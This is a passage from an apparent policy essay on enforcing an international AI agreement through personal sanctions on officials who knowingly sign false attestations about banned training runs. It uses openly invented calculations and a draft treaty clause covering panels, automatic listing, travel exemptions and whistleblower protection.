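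Courts can also overturn such penalties. In July 2026 the US judge James Boasberg blocked the policy of refusing visas to foreigners who research disinformation and hate speech, the Ukrainian news site Internetua reported, citing Reuters. He found that it violated the constitutional protection of free speech. A penalty for knowingly lying to inspectors would be easier to defend, since American law protects such lies far less than research or advocacy. But if officials could sanction people for criticizing the agreement, the penalty would be open to the same challenge.

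### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts of the decision fit together. Suppose a company has carried out a banned training run and its government wants the head of computing to sign that it did not. If she refuses, she may lose her job or her family may lose permission to travel. If she signs, she risks foreign sanctions. Leaving conscience aside, she signs the lie if

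detection × proof × listing × loss < home penalty

Detection is the chance that inspectors discover the training run. Proof is the chance that, once they discover it, they can show she knew about it. Listing is the chance that governments then agree to put her on the list. The loss and the home penalty are measured in years of pay.

If the chance of detection is 0.5, of proof 0.6 and of listing 0.2, her overall chance of being listed is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06. If being listed would cost her ten years' pay, the expected cost of lying is 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 years' pay. Refusing to sign would cost her three years' pay, so she signs. The table varies one or two of these assumptions at a time.

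| Case | Detection | Proof | Listing | Loss | Expected cost of lying | Home penalty | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing by consensus | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.6 | 3 | Signs |
| Listing by consensus, perfect inspectors | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 | 3 | Signs |
| Automatic listing | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 10 | 2.7 | 3 | Signs |
| Automatic listing, smaller home penalty | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 10 | 2.7 | 2 | Refuses |
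| The same, but her government makes up half the loss | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5 | 1.35 | 2 | Signs |

Even perfect inspectors would not deter her if governments rarely agree to sanction anyone. Automatic listing helps far more but is not quite enough by itself. She refuses only if the penalty she faces at home for refusing also drops to two.

That result is fragile. With automatic listing and a home penalty of two years' pay, the loss has to exceed 7.4 years' pay to deter her, so her government could change her mind by covering a little over a quarter of her loss. Delay could also change her mind. The United States took almost five years to sanction A.Q. Khan after his confession. If she values a loss 10% less for each year of delay, an expected cost of 2.7 years' pay after five years counts as only about 1.6, which is less than the home penalty, so she signs. Daniel Geiges, the engineer in Khan's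 network who feared for his job and pension, seems to have reasoned similarly.

Requiring several signatures could help, because one refusal would reveal a problem. If each of five signers had an independent 20% chance of refusing to lie, at least one would refuse 67% of the time. But a government planning a violation would choose signers it trusted, and their decisions would not be independent.

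Based on the numbers, reducing the home penalty also seems worthwhile, and some countries are working on it. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken the law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would extend the bill to people who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state's AI law. That could cover an order to sign a false statement, provided Congress had written the international agreement into federal law.

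EU law has protected employees who report violations of the AI Act from retaliation since 2 August 2026, and they can report anonymously to the EU's AI Office, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. Such laws help most when a company wants to lie but its government does not. No foreign law can protect a Chinese manager from her own government, or an American manager if the US government were behind the violation.

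Rewards for whistleblowers can make detection more likely. According to Baker and colleagues, the US securities regulator awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, and a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fine. An engineer who could earn that much by reporting a false attestation is a risk to everyone who signed it, although the money is worth much less to someone who cannot leave the country to spend it.

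### A draft clause

A sanctions clause for false attestations could have five parts:

1. **Trigger:** The signer made a statement of fact that was false on an important point, and she knew it.
2. **Finding:** An independent panel decides by majority whether that happened, after hearing the signer.
3. **Listing:** Thirty days after a finding against her, all parties to the agreement freeze her assets and refuse her entry, unless two-thirds of the governments entitled to vote reject the listing.
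4. **Exemptions:** She may travel to inspections, interviews, hearings and negotiations if the host country gives notice.
5. **Removal:** The panel does not list a signer who corrects her statement before she learns of an investigation. Anyone it does list can come off by giving a full account, and every listing ends after five years unless the panel renews it.

Unlike the UN travel ban on North Korean officials, the clause does not cover a signer's relatives, because they did not make the attestation. Including them would also make the clause harder for democratic governments to defend in court.

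### Proving that the signer knew

The hardest part of the trigger to prove is that the signer knew the statement was false. A company could give its head of computing incomplete records, so that she signs a false statement in good faith. Sanctioning her anyway would punish her for other people's deception, but requiring proof of actual knowledge would encourage companies to keep their signers ignorant.

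A partial answer is to have signers state what they checked as well as what they concluded. The head of computing would attest that she had seen the usage records for every cluster on a specified list. If she had not seen them, she would know her statement was false. The clause could also treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, as criminal law in some countries does. Neither rule would help if the records were well forged.

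The company might also choose a signatory who has no assets abroad and no wish to travel. The agreement could prevent this by naming the posts whose holders must sign. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to check whether someone really does a job, such as reviewing publications and asking questions that a person in that role could answer. A government could still appoint a loyal official to the real post, as Iran has done with its nuclear agency.

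### Who would find the facts

An independent panel needs access to evidence, and the accused government controls much of it. *Article X* would require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, if a majority of the treaty's executive council approved. But the inspectors would also need that country's approval. The draft provides for lists of inspectors approved in advance, which would make it harder for the country to stall by withholding approval.

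If a government refused access anyway, other countries could reasonably treat the refusal as a violation by the state, but it would not show that a particular manager had lied. Personal sanctions would therefore be weakest in the least cooperative states, where penalties on the state or the company would have to replace them.

Intelligence agencies may have the best evidence but be unwilling to show it to the panel. The EU Council lost the Fulmen case because it did not produce evidence. If the panel relied on secret claims, the accused government could dismiss its findings as a rival's propaganda. Requiring evidence that the signer could answer would let some liars escape, but that seems preferable, since one of the panel's main purposes is to be believed.

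Inspectors may also find evidence that is suspicious but inconclusive. Baker and colleagues list several responses to such findings, including questions, closer inspection, temporary shutdowns of computing clusters, and partial penalties. Partial penalties could make sense for a company or state that repeatedly commits small, ambiguous violations. But inconclusive evidence that an individual lied should lead to further investigation, not a partial sanctions listing.

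Honest signers need this caution because even a low error rate can make a large share of the panel's findings wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 signers have lied. The panel proves six of the lies but also wrongly finds against 2% of the 90 honest signers, or about two people. Roughly a quarter of the people it finds against would then be innocent. A hearing before the listing would prevent some of these errors. It would also give a guilty signer time to move her money, so the panel might need the power to freeze assets for a few weeks while it decides.

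### Listing unless governments vote it down

Automatic listing is modeled on snapback, which restored the Iran sanctions because the Council did not vote to keep them lifted. If listing instead required a committee's consensus, the signer's own government or a single ally could block it. Under the draft rule, neither her government nor the one that accused her would have a vote. In a body of fifteen governments, nine of the remaining thirteen would have to reject the listing to stop it.

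The same rule makes mistakes harder to reverse, because an innocent signer would also need the support of nine governments to get off the list. Copying snapback exactly would make this even harder, since a permanent member of the Security Council could veto her removal. An independent reviewer, with powers like those of the Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list, could remove her name without waiting for governments to agree.

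A second problem is getting powerful states to accept the rule. China, Russia and the United States have all used their ability to block decisions about the Iran sanctions, and none is likely to give it up easily. They are probably most likely to do so while negotiating the agreement, when nobody knows whose citizen the panel will accuse first. But a state can accept a rule and later deny that it was properly applied, as China and Russia have done with snapback after voting for the resolution that created it. If China rejected a listing, its banks would not freeze the signer's money. The listing would then take effect only in countries that accepted it, and 0.9 would overstate the chance of a real penalty.

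A treaty clause would bind only the countries that joined the treaty. The Security Council could bind every UN member by adopting the clause in a resolution in advance, but any permanent member could veto that resolution.

### Travel for inspections and talks

A travel-ban exemption in an AI agreement should not let one government block a trip, as the United States blocked Mohammad Eslami's trip to Vienna. A head of computing who lied about a training run may be the person best able to explain what happened, and she would have to travel to be interviewed in a neutral country. The host country should therefore have to notify the other parties but not get their consent.

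A government could abuse these exemptions by describing a shopping trip as a negotiation. Limiting each exemption to a named meeting, fixed dates and a direct route would reduce the abuse without giving anyone a veto. These limits would not stop the signer's own government from refusing to let her leave or sending an official to sit beside her at the interview. *Article X* would forbid restrictions on the movement of people who report violations, but a government could easily give another reason for keeping her at home, such as an investigation into leaked technology.

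### Rewarding a correction

A signer should be able to get off the list through her own conduct, which most people on the nuclear lists could not do. Correcting a false attestation early may be more useful to other countries than her punishment, because it could reveal a banned training run while there is still time to stop it.

However, a rule that let the signer wait until investigators arrived before correcting her statement would let her lie at little risk. Suppose she managed this in half of the cases that would otherwise have led to a listing. In the example with automatic listing, the expected penalty for lying would fall from 2.7 to 1.35, below the home penalty of two, and she would again choose to sign the false statement. The draft therefore protects her fully only if she comes forward before she knows about an investigation. A later confession could shorten the listing but not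 prevent it.

Correcting a false attestation may also be more dangerous for the signer than refusing to sign, because she would be telling foreign inspectors what her government has done rather than only raising their suspicion. She would need a confidential way to do so, such as the regular visits that Baker and colleagues propose. Asylum would help only if her family could leave too, and China's new travel rules for executives' families could make that impossible.

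A signer who secretly corrected her attestation could still be exposed. If the panel later listed only the other four of five signers, their government would have a good idea who had talked, much as the Tinner family's absence from the 2009 Khan list raised questions about spying. The panel could list her with the others and privately agree to remove her later, but she would then have to accept a foreign penalty even though she had told the truth.

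### Honest people who refuse to sign

Some honest managers would refuse to sign because they feared a wrongful finding against them. If the chance of such a finding is 2%, the chance that it leads to listing is 90%, and listing means losing ten years' pay, then signing has an expected cost of 0.18 years' pay. That is much less than a penalty at home of two years' pay for refusing. But an engineer in California who could join another company next week might decide that signing wasn't worth even that small risk. Protecting people who refuse makes lies less likely, but also makes it easier for honest people to refuse.

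A refusal is weaker evidence of a violation when more signers at compliant companies also refuse. Suppose 10 of the same 100 signers work for companies that are breaking the rules, and eight of those 10 refuse. If only nine of the other 90 refuse, nearly half of all refusals point to a violation. If 36 of the 90 refuse out of fear, fewer than one in five do. Inspectors would then waste most of their follow-up visits on compliant companies, and a company that was breaking the rules could plausibly blame its missing signature on cautious lawyers.

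Honest people would be more willing to sign narrow statements. A head of computing can reasonably vouch for the records of her own clusters, but not for every team in a company of several thousand people. Employers could cover signers' legal costs, and the panel could let a signer record her doubts beside her signature. If she wrote "I have not seen the records for the site in Nevada", she could sign without fear, and inspectors would know where to look first.
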